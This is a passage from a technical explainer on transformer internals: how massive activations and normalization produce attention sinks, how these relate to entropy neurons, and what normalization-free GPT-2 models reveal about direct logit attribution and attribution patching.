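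This kind of MLP produces massive activations efficiently, but models can also produce them without it. The largest activation was 3,369 in a model the team trained with an ordinary GELU MLP and 637 in one with only attention layers. The attention-only model built up its large values over several layers.

### How normalization turns the spike into a sink

Before the next attention layer reads the first token, RMSNorm rescales its vector $h$ to $\tilde{h} = \sqrt{d}\,h / \lVert h \rVert$.

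Suppose $d$ is 4,096, two coordinates are 2,000 and 1,000, and all the others have a size of about 1.

| | Two massive coordinates | Every other coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Before normalization | 2,000 and 1,000 | 1 |
| After normalization | 57.2 and 28.6 | 0.029 |
| Before, with the massive values doubled | 4,000 and 2,000 | 1 |
| After, with the massive values doubled | 57.2 and 28.6 | 0.014 |

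No normalized coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 here. Two coordinates account for almost all of the normalized vector's length, and the ratio between them hardly varies, so the vector is nearly the same whichever token came first. As with an entropy neuron, extra length in a few directions makes normalization shrink everything else, but here it shrinks what the model has stored about the first token rather than the logits.

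Doubling the massive values hardly changes the normalized vector, so beyond a certain size a larger norm shouldn't strengthen the sink. Training runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues are consistent with this. Training without weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, but the model had fewer sinks.

A head computes the first token's key from this nearly constant vector. Let $C$ be the set of massive coordinates, and $m_i$ the vector by which the head's key weights multiply coordinate $i$. The key is then approximately

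$$k \approx \sum_{i \in C} \tilde{h}_i\,m_i$$

Because $C$ contains only a few coordinates, the first token's key is nearly the same in every text, and a head can learn queries that point towards it by default. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in heads with sinks, queries lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has a long residual stream vector but unusually short keys and values. It still gets a high attention score because the angle between the query and its key is small. The large norm of the residual stream vector therefore helps by making the direction of the key predictable.

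### Do sinks and entropy neurons use the same directions?

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) provides a link to entropy neurons. Cancedda sorted the singular directions of the unembedding in LLaMA2 models and called the part of the residual stream in the last 5% of them "dark signals", because it has little direct effect on the logits. In LLaMA2 13B, the MLP in layer 3, counting from zero, writes a very long vector at the first token that lies almost entirely in these directions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues later identified the same MLP as the source of the massive activations. In the 70B model, the vector forms in two steps, at layers 2 and 8.

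To find out whether the dark signals matter, Cancedda removed parts of this MLP's output and measured the loss on 405 short texts. The loss stayed high until the filter let the last 5% of directions through. This could have meant that many tokens store useful information there, so Cancedda tried two variations on the residual stream:

- **Swapping between texts.** Each token received the dark component of the token at the same position in another text. The first token was the same start marker in every text, so its vector didn't change. The last 5% of directions no longer had any special importance.
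- **Filtering only the first token.** The last 5% became important again.

The model therefore depends on the dark signals mainly at the first token. When Cancedda kept the last 5% of directions but removed the 25% just above them, after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. Filtering out the dark signals instead often made the generated text repetitive. Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens.

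Stolfo and colleagues took the last 40 directions of LLaMA2 7B as the effective null space of its entropy neurons. Cancedda's last 5% contains about 205 directions in that model, so it should include nearly all of those 40. But a space that large has room for about 205 directions at right angles to each other, so two vectors can both be dark and still point in unrelated directions. In LLaMA2 13B, for example, Cancedda found other tokens that attract a lot of attention and carry strong dark signals, and their vectors had a cosine of about zero with the first token's.

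Similarly, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that some directions in this space affect entropy in Gemma 2 2B while others barely do. The best interpretation so far is that sinks and entropy neurons use the same region of the residual stream but not necessarily the same directions. Measuring the cosine between the first token's massive vector in LLaMA2 7B and the output weights of neuron 3228, the model's strongest entropy neuron, would test this directly, but none of the studies described here reports that measurement.

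Even if the directions coincided, the two mechanisms would hardly interfere. The massive vector is present at a few tokens in the middle layers, and late layers remove it, while entropy neurons write in the last layer at every position.

It is less clear why the massive vector should be dark. Cancedda's explanation is that darkness minimizes how much a head disturbs the next prediction when it attends to the sink. But the head applies its own value and output weights to the first token's vector, which could turn a dark vector into one that the unembedding reads. The first token's value vectors have small norms, which limits the disturbance more directly.

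Qiu and colleagues report that in several recent models, a few coordinates are large at nearly every token, not just the first. These coordinates, which they call residual sinks, resemble entropy neurons more closely than the first token's large coordinates do. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model, coordinate 304 was consistently large, and the learned weight $\gamma$ that multiplies it after the division fell as low as 0.004, while most other weights were near 1. The coordinate therefore adds to the scale but contributes almost nothing to the normalized output, like the near-null directions that Xu found in Qwen3. Qiu and colleagues didn't test whether residual sinks affect confidence.

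### Sinks without massive activations

To separate the first token's large norm from attention sinks, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, using different types of normalization. The standard design, pre-norm, normalizes only the input to each block, so a block can add an output of any size to the residual stream. Sandwich norm also normalizes the block's output. In a second version of sandwich norm, the input normalization applies only to queries and keys.

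DynamicTanh replaces normalization altogether. It passes each coordinate separately through an S-shaped function with learned parameters $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

Since the function treats every coordinate on its own, a large value in one can't shrink the others.

| Normalization | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
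| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich norm | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Sandwich norm, queries and keys only | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The sink ratio is the share of heads in which some position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average. With sandwich norm, the largest activation fell by 86%, but the sink ratio barely changed.

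The sandwich result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the other 4,095 coordinates had a size of about 1, a single value of 520 would still account for 98.5% of the vector's squared length, and normalization would produce nearly the same sparse vector as before. The comparison doesn't report the size of the other coordinates, so we can't tell whether this happened. The DynamicTanh result is stronger evidence. DynamicTanh doesn't divide by the vector's size, so one large value can't shrink the others, yet the model that used it had the most sinks. The team found that this model still used the first token as a stable reference point, by some other means.

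Massive activations can also occur with few sinks. When the team trained a model only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, its largest activation reached 38,470 but its sink ratio fell to 13.0%. They conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction by letting heads ignore distant tokens. However, they measured sinks on 64-token texts and had never directly trained this model to predict at such early positions, which could explain some of the drop.

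Barbero and colleagues expect longer training contexts to strengthen sinks, and report that their own training runs confirm it. But in the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained on early positions, raising the maximum context from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the sink ratio only from 42.1% to 46.0%.

Most sinks disappear when heads have an explicit way to turn off their output. When the team let the model scale each channel of the attention output by a number computed from the current token, the sink ratio fell to 4.5% and the largest activation to 202, with a perplexity of 10.0. This supports the idea that heads use sinks to reduce their own output. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models instead add a learned sink to each head's softmax. Qiu and colleagues found neither attention sinks nor massive activations at the real tokens in these models, though residual sinks remained.

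### Does removing the large values hurt the model?

The two groups disagree about how much DynamicTanh hurts performance. In the 7B models, DynamicTanh gave about the same perplexity as pre-norm. Qiu and colleagues trained 2B models on 120 billion tokens and got a final loss of 2.216 with DynamicTanh and 1.964 with their standard model, which means perplexity was about 29% higher with DynamicTanh.

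The learning rate could explain much of this. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, but the DynamicTanh model converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Sun, Canziani and colleagues usually trained at 0.0003, so their standard model didn't have the advantage of a higher rate. The groups also used different model sizes and data. When Qiu and colleagues added gates to the attention and DynamicTanh layers, the model's loss came within 0.018 of that of an RMSNorm model with similar gates. The rescaling from normalization therefore seems useful, but a model can get it in other ways.

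Capping large values while leaving everything else unchanged does more harm. When Qiu and colleagues capped activations at 100 or less in the standard 2B model, training failed. A cap of 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. With gated attention, training succeeded with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by 0.003. So an ordinary model may rely heavily on massive activations even though a differently built model can do without them.

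### Why training makes the norm so large

If sinks can form without massive activations, their role in attention doesn't explain why the values become so extreme. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the gradients, the signals that tell each weight how to change during training. For one head, the gradient that reaches the first token's value is

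$$\nabla_{v_1} L = \sum_t a_{t1}\,\nabla_{y_t} L$$

where $y_t$ is the head's output at position $t$. If many later tokens attend to the first one, their gradients accumulate there. Across the models they examined, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average at the next 31 tokens.

A large norm reduces this gradient before it reaches earlier layers. If $x$ is the input to RMSNorm, $\tilde{x}$ its output and $s$ the scale, then

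$$\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert \le \frac{\max_i |\gamma_i|}{s}\,\lVert \nabla_{\tilde{x}} L \rVert$$

Doubling the length of $x$ doubles $s$ and halves this limit. The first token's vector can therefore become very long with little effect on what later layers compute, and the extra length limits its otherwise large gradients.

To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models that multiply each value vector by

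$$\phi = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + C}$$

where $C$ is a positive constant that each head can adjust. Sink tokens have short values, so the factor weakens the gradients there the most. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the typical ratio of the first token's gradient to that of other early tokens fell from about 40 to 5.6. The massive activations became much smaller, while the sinks remained.

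This modification also shrinks the values that the head uses, so Chen and colleagues trained another model in which the factor changed only the gradients. That model computed its predictions with the same formula as an ordinary model. The massive activations still shrank, and many sinks survived. This is strong evidence that gradients from sinks encourage massive activations, at least in the small Llama-style models they trained. The chain from spike to sink suggests the opposite order, but both accounts could be right. Sinks could drive the growth during training, and the resulting vector could then keep the sinks stable in the trained model.

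McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) followed this growth over training in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. They trained small models and studied checkpoints of Pythia models. Chance determines which coordinates become massive. Three training runs of Pythia 410M, identical except for their random seed, had no overlap in their three largest coordinates. In one run, the final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

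Weight decay limits how large the values become. In the model that McClendon and colleagues propose, the push to grow weakens in proportion to $1/m$ as the magnitude $m$ increases, while the pull of weight decay strengthens in proportion to $m$. With $\lambda$ as the weight decay coefficient and $c$ as a constant, the two balance when

$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad m = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}$$

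Cutting weight decay to a quarter should therefore double the peak. In 51-million-parameter models trained with a range of weight decay coefficients, the peaks followed this pattern closely. With no weight decay, the massive activation was still growing when training ended. The formula doesn't cover what happens after the peak, when the activation shrinks even though the weights that produce it may keep growing.

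Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 of Pythia 410M's training, the share of the squared length of the first token's vector in its top three coordinates rose from 55% to 99%. At step 16,000, removing one of the three lowered the share of attention going to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08, so the coordinates can partly compensate for each other. By the end of training, the other coordinates hold only about 1% of the squared length, so the same test on the final model could have a much larger effect.

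McClendon and colleagues also found that the raw gradients supporting the massive coordinates were about 100 times too weak to withstand weight decay. The weights survived because AdamW, the usual training algorithm, divides each gradient by a measure of its recent size, which greatly amplifies small but persistent gradients. Entropy neurons also have large output weights that survive weight decay, which suggests that these neurons lower the loss. If AdamW sustains their weights in the same way, the large weights show that the benefit is consistent, but not that it is large.

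### What happens in GPT-2 without normalization

Dividing by a fixed number instead of the vector's own size removes several reasons for the first token's vector to be long. The extra length no longer shrinks the other coordinates. It also no longer weakens the gradients, since the derivative of a linear map doesn't depend on its input. A vector ten times as long would also be ten times as large when it enters each attention and MLP layer.

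Baroni and colleagues compared token norms across versions of GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 text sequences. In the original model and the fine-tuned control, the first token's norm rose from about 500 to 3,600. They traced the largest increase to attention in layer 3, whereas in the Llama models it comes from an MLP. In the normalization-free model, the first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500 in every layer. Because the control was also fine-tuned, fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the difference. The training penalty on variation in the final scale probably contributed, but they saw the same change in runs without it.

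The sinks mostly survived. The share of heads in which the first token receives at least 30% of the attention fell from 55.3% (uncertainty interval 53.1% to 58.1%) in the original model to 45.3% (42.0% to 48.5%) in the model without normalization. The intervals don't overlap, so the drop is probably real. But this comparison uses the original model rather than the control, so fine-tuning could account for part of the drop.

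The 45.3% here and the 46.0% for the 7B pre-norm model are not comparable. Baroni and colleagues count only attention to the first token, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues count a sink at any position in the first half of the text. The measured share of sinks also tends to fall as texts get longer, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found. Each figure is useful only for comparing models within the same study.

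How the remaining sinks work is unknown. The heads still have to distribute all their attention, so a token that can receive it harmlessly is still useful. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and the one for the first position is the same in every text. Heads could use this vector to identify the first token without any massive activation. One could test this by replacing the first position's vector with another position's in both the original GPT-2 and the normalization-free model, then comparing what share of its sinks each loses. Llama models have no such vector, so removing their normalization could affect sinks more.

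## Can a normalization-free model stand in for the original in interpretability research?

A normalization-free GPT-2 can stand in for the original on some questions, but not on how the original controls its confidence, because removing normalization disables the entropy neurons. Replacing the varying divisors with constants lets researchers calculate each component's direct contribution to the logits exactly. It doesn't make attribution patching, a common shortcut for finding the components behind a behaviour, more accurate.

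Heimersheim removed normalization from GPT-2 Small mainly to give researchers a capable language model that is easier to analyze. Heimersheim argued that understanding any such model would be a major success, even if the findings applied to no other model. A second aim was to learn about models with normalization, but Heimersheim didn't know whether findings would transfer to them. Baroni and colleagues also advise caution about this, because their normalization-free models are internally similar to the originals but not identical.

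### What a constant divisor simplifies

In an ordinary model, direct logit attribution splits a logit into contributions that add up to the logit but don't predict the effect of removing a component. Recomputing the final normalization scale after each removal gives the exact direct effect, but these effects don't add up to the logit.

The toy model from the first section shows the difference. Its residual stream is $(3, 4)$, the sum of $(3, 0)$ from one component and $(0, 4)$ from another. The unembedding row is $(10, 0)$, and the logit is 6.

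| | Fall in the logit without $(3, 0)$ | Fall in the logit without $(0, 4)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale recomputed | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Divisor fixed at 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

With a fixed divisor, the same numbers add up to the logit and predict the effect of each removal.

Constant divisors also simplify the attention layers. Suppose component $a$ adds $c_a^t$ to the stream at position $t$. Leaving biases aside, the dot product of a query at position $t$ and a key at position $j$ is then a sum over pairs of components:

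$$q_t \cdot k_j = \frac{1}{\bar{s}^2}\sum_{a,b}\left(W_Q\,c_a^t\right)\cdot\left(W_K\,c_b^j\right)$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key weights. In an ordinary model, the divisor is $s_t s_j$ instead of $\bar{s}^2$, and each of those scales depends on every component that has written to its position. A component can therefore affect almost everything downstream just by changing the length of the residual stream vector. Constant divisors remove these side effects, but the softmax in attention and the activation function in the MLP layers are still nonlinear.

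### The error of direct logit attribution in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues measured the error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. For each head, they compared the direct logit attribution for the correct next token with the exact direct effect. If $A_i$ is the attribution and $D_i$ the exact effect in case $i$, the error is

$$\frac{\sum_i |A_i - D_i|}{\sum_i |D_i|} \times 100\%$$

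For example, if the exact effects are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 and the attributions are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2, each attribution is off by 0.1. The exact effects have an average absolute value of 0.2, so the error is 50%.

| GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned control | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Normalization-free | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

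The intervals for the first two models overlap so much that the control's error may be no higher than the original's. Baroni and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the intervals. Half a million tokens would normally give much narrower intervals, so the width probably reflects large differences between the model's 144 heads. The team saw no consistent proportion between the error and the effect, so an error of about 50% doesn't mean that every attribution is off by half, and multiplying all the attributions by a correction factor wouldn't fix them.

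The normalization-free model's error is zero because removing a head can't change a constant divisor. The original model's 49% error probably overstates how badly direct logit attribution misjudges a head's effect on the prediction. As with self-repair, a change of scale affects a single logit more than the gaps between logits, and subtracting a head's whole output tends to change the scale more than other ablations do.

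Nor does one need a normalization-free model to avoid this error. If $x$ is the final stream (with its mean subtracted, for LayerNorm) and $c$ is a component's output, the ratio of the new scale $s'$ to the old scale $s$ follows from two dot products:

$$\frac{s'}{s} \approx \sqrt{1 - \frac{2\,x\cdot c - \lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}}$$

A researcher can therefore calculate the exact direct effect of every attention head in the original model with little extra computation. In the normalization-free model, unlike in the original, these effects sum to the logit.

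### Attribution patching did not improve

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which of two people gives the other something. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single internal activation with its value from the other, and records the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every activation tested. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each difference in activation by the gradient of the output:

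$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f \cdot (a' - a)$$

Here $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ is its replacement, and $f$ is the output measure.

Normalization looked like a major source of error in this estimate. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". The table below uses the toy model to show why, comparing the true change in the logit with two estimates, one from the ordinary gradient and one from a gradient that treats the scale as a constant.

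| Change to the stream | True change | Ordinary gradient | Scale held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| $(3, 0)$ to $(3, 4)$ | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| $(3, 4)$ to $(3, 0)$ | +4 | +3.84 | 0 |

In the first row, the patch replaces one signal with another of the same length. The ordinary gradient is zero because the normalized vector points in the same direction as the unembedding row, so a tiny change in the stream has no effect on the logit. Holding the scale constant gives the right answer. The second row is like switching on an entropy neuron, and both estimates miss the effect. The third row reverses that change, and only the ordinary gradient detects it.

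Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing normalization makes attribution patching more accurate in practice. They used 480 two-name prompts and patched the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching is known to work badly. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the normalization-free model's total from the fine-tuned control's. A positive difference would have meant that removal helped, but the average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

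The errors were slightly larger without normalization, but the difference was small compared with the variation between layers. If the twelve layers were independent, the uncertainty of the average would be about 0.024, so the result is consistent with no change. The team reports the difference but not the total error, so we can't express it as a percentage.

They conclude that other nonlinearities probably limit attribution patching. That is the most natural reading, but the experiment covers one task in one small model. Removing normalization could also increase the error from another nonlinearity. If a patch doubles the length of the residual stream at two positions, the attention scores between them barely change in an ordinary model. With constant divisors, the scores become about four times as large before the softmax, which could make a linear estimate less accurate.

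Two other studies are consistent with their conclusion. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They assume, without testing it, that LayerNorm is nearly linear in its usual range, and a patch to the whole residual stream can take it well outside that range.

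Zhang and Wang also offer a remedy that leaves the model intact. They add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion to the estimate:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass, and researchers can apply it only to the components whose estimates look unreliable. In Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the patch into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

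*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the gradient instead, treating the normalization scale, the attention weights and part of each activation function as constants. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation between its estimates and activation patching results from 0.006 to 0.956 on 100 two-name prompts. As in the first row of the table, treating the scale as constant can give a better estimate than including its gradient.

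But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues changed all these parts at once, so we can't tell how much the frozen scale contributed. Baroni and colleagues' result suggests that attention and the activation functions account for most of the gain. One could check this by applying the changes one at a time in both the original and the normalization-free model.

### A stand-in without working entropy neurons

The normalization-free model can't show how entropy neurons regulate confidence in the original because those neurons no longer regulate confidence once normalization is removed. Anyone who studied only the normalization-free model would conclude that the neurons are useless, which is true of that model but not of the original. The differences in confidence and calibration described earlier also make it a poor guide to when the original makes less confident predictions.

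The entropy neurons no longer work in the normalization-free model, but a researcher couldn't tell this from these weight measurements alone. The neurons keep their large output weights and low logit variance. Baroni and colleagues also found that the unembedding's singular values, and the top neuron's alignment with the unembedding's weakest directions, were almost identical in the normalization-free model and the control.

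Searching the weights is therefore a good way to find candidates, but it can't establish what they do. The same problem could arise whenever someone modifies a trained model and then infers from its weights that a mechanism is intact.

Some evidence indicates that broader features of the computation survive. On the two-name prompts, attribution patching gave very similar results across layers in all three versions of GPT-2 Small. This suggests that information about the names affects the output at similar places, although patching the whole residual stream can't show whether the same heads and neurons are responsible.

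### What a frozen scale hides in ordinary models

Most researchers keep the original model and freeze its normalization scale during analysis. This is a milder approximation than a constant divisor, because each token keeps its own scale and the model's output on the text doesn't change. But it leaves out any effect a component has by changing the scale.

Heimersheim argued that this practice probably hides nothing important, since GPT-2 Small works almost as well after fine-tuning with constant divisors. This shows that a model can adapt to having its normalization removed, but the original model may still use it. Average loss is also a poor test of whether it does, because entropy neurons barely affect average loss.

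Researchers often label a sparse autoencoder's units by the tokens they activate on and the tokens they promote through the unembedding. Sun and colleagues found that neither method works well for units aligned with the weakest unembedding directions in Gemma 2 2B, because these units activate in no obvious pattern and mostly promote tokens the model rarely saw in training. Yet the combined activation of one pair, 13748 and 14325, closely tracks the entropy of the model's predictions. Units aligned with these weak directions make up 40% of the autoencoder's frequently active units at layer 25, so a researcher who dismissed them as noise could miss part of the confidence mechanism.

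Attribution graphs have the same limitation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed them at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* to show how a model produces a particular token. They replace the MLP layers with a trained substitute made of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they add back whatever the substitute fails to reproduce and freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators. With these frozen, the features affect each other linearly, and each edge in the graph is a feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight.

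The frozen model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, but it may respond differently to a change. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes to an 18-layer research model and its frozen counterpart. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew in later layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect that the missing normalization denominators cause much of the error in size. Attention can't explain it, because they froze the attention patterns in both models, but errors in the substitute MLP layers could contribute.

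An entropy neuron's counterpart would probably be pruned from such a graph. A feature in the last layer can connect only to the output logits, and its edges are close to zero if it writes in a direction that the unembedding maps to almost zero. The usual pruning keeps the features with the most influence on the logits. Follow-up experiments wouldn't reveal the omission if they tested only the features left in the graph.

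Freezing the normalization denominators also hides effects in earlier layers. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows substantially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues describe one proposed explanation, in which a layer writes new information at a larger scale and normalization then shrinks the old information, so the layer doesn't have to erase it. A graph with frozen denominators can show features that keep amplifying a signal, but it can't show the growing scale that makes the amplification necessary.

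*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to explain attention patterns, which the original method freezes along with the normalization terms. But three papers from 2026 still treat the normalization terms as constants: *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*

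The graphs can still explain why a model ranks one token above another, because rescaling hardly ever changes their order, but they can't fully explain why the model gives the higher-ranked token a probability of 60% instead of 90%.

### Choosing the model and the measurement

Any claim about an ordinary model's confidence still needs to be tested by running the double ablation described earlier on that model and recording the final scale. If a component has little effect when the scale is held fixed, but removing it changes the scale substantially, direct logit attribution and attribution graphs will both underestimate its effect.

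Comparisons with a normalization-free model also need the fine-tuned control, because fine-tuning alone weakened the entropy neurons.

| Question | Is a normalization-free model suitable? |
|---|---|
| How can a model of GPT-2's quality perform a task? | Yes, and its direct contributions to the logits add up exactly. |
| Does some behaviour need a varying scale? | Yes, with a fine-tuned control. |
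| Which components does the original use for a task? | Only to suggest candidates, which then need testing in the original. |
| How does the original regulate its confidence? | No, because the scale can no longer respond. |

Normalization-free models are most useful for learning about normalization itself when they show which behaviours survive without it. Attention sinks, for example, survived without a very large first-token norm. A behaviour that disappears is harder to interpret. The original model may have depended on the varying scale to produce it, or the normalization-free model may have lost it while adapting to constant divisors, which the control never had to do.
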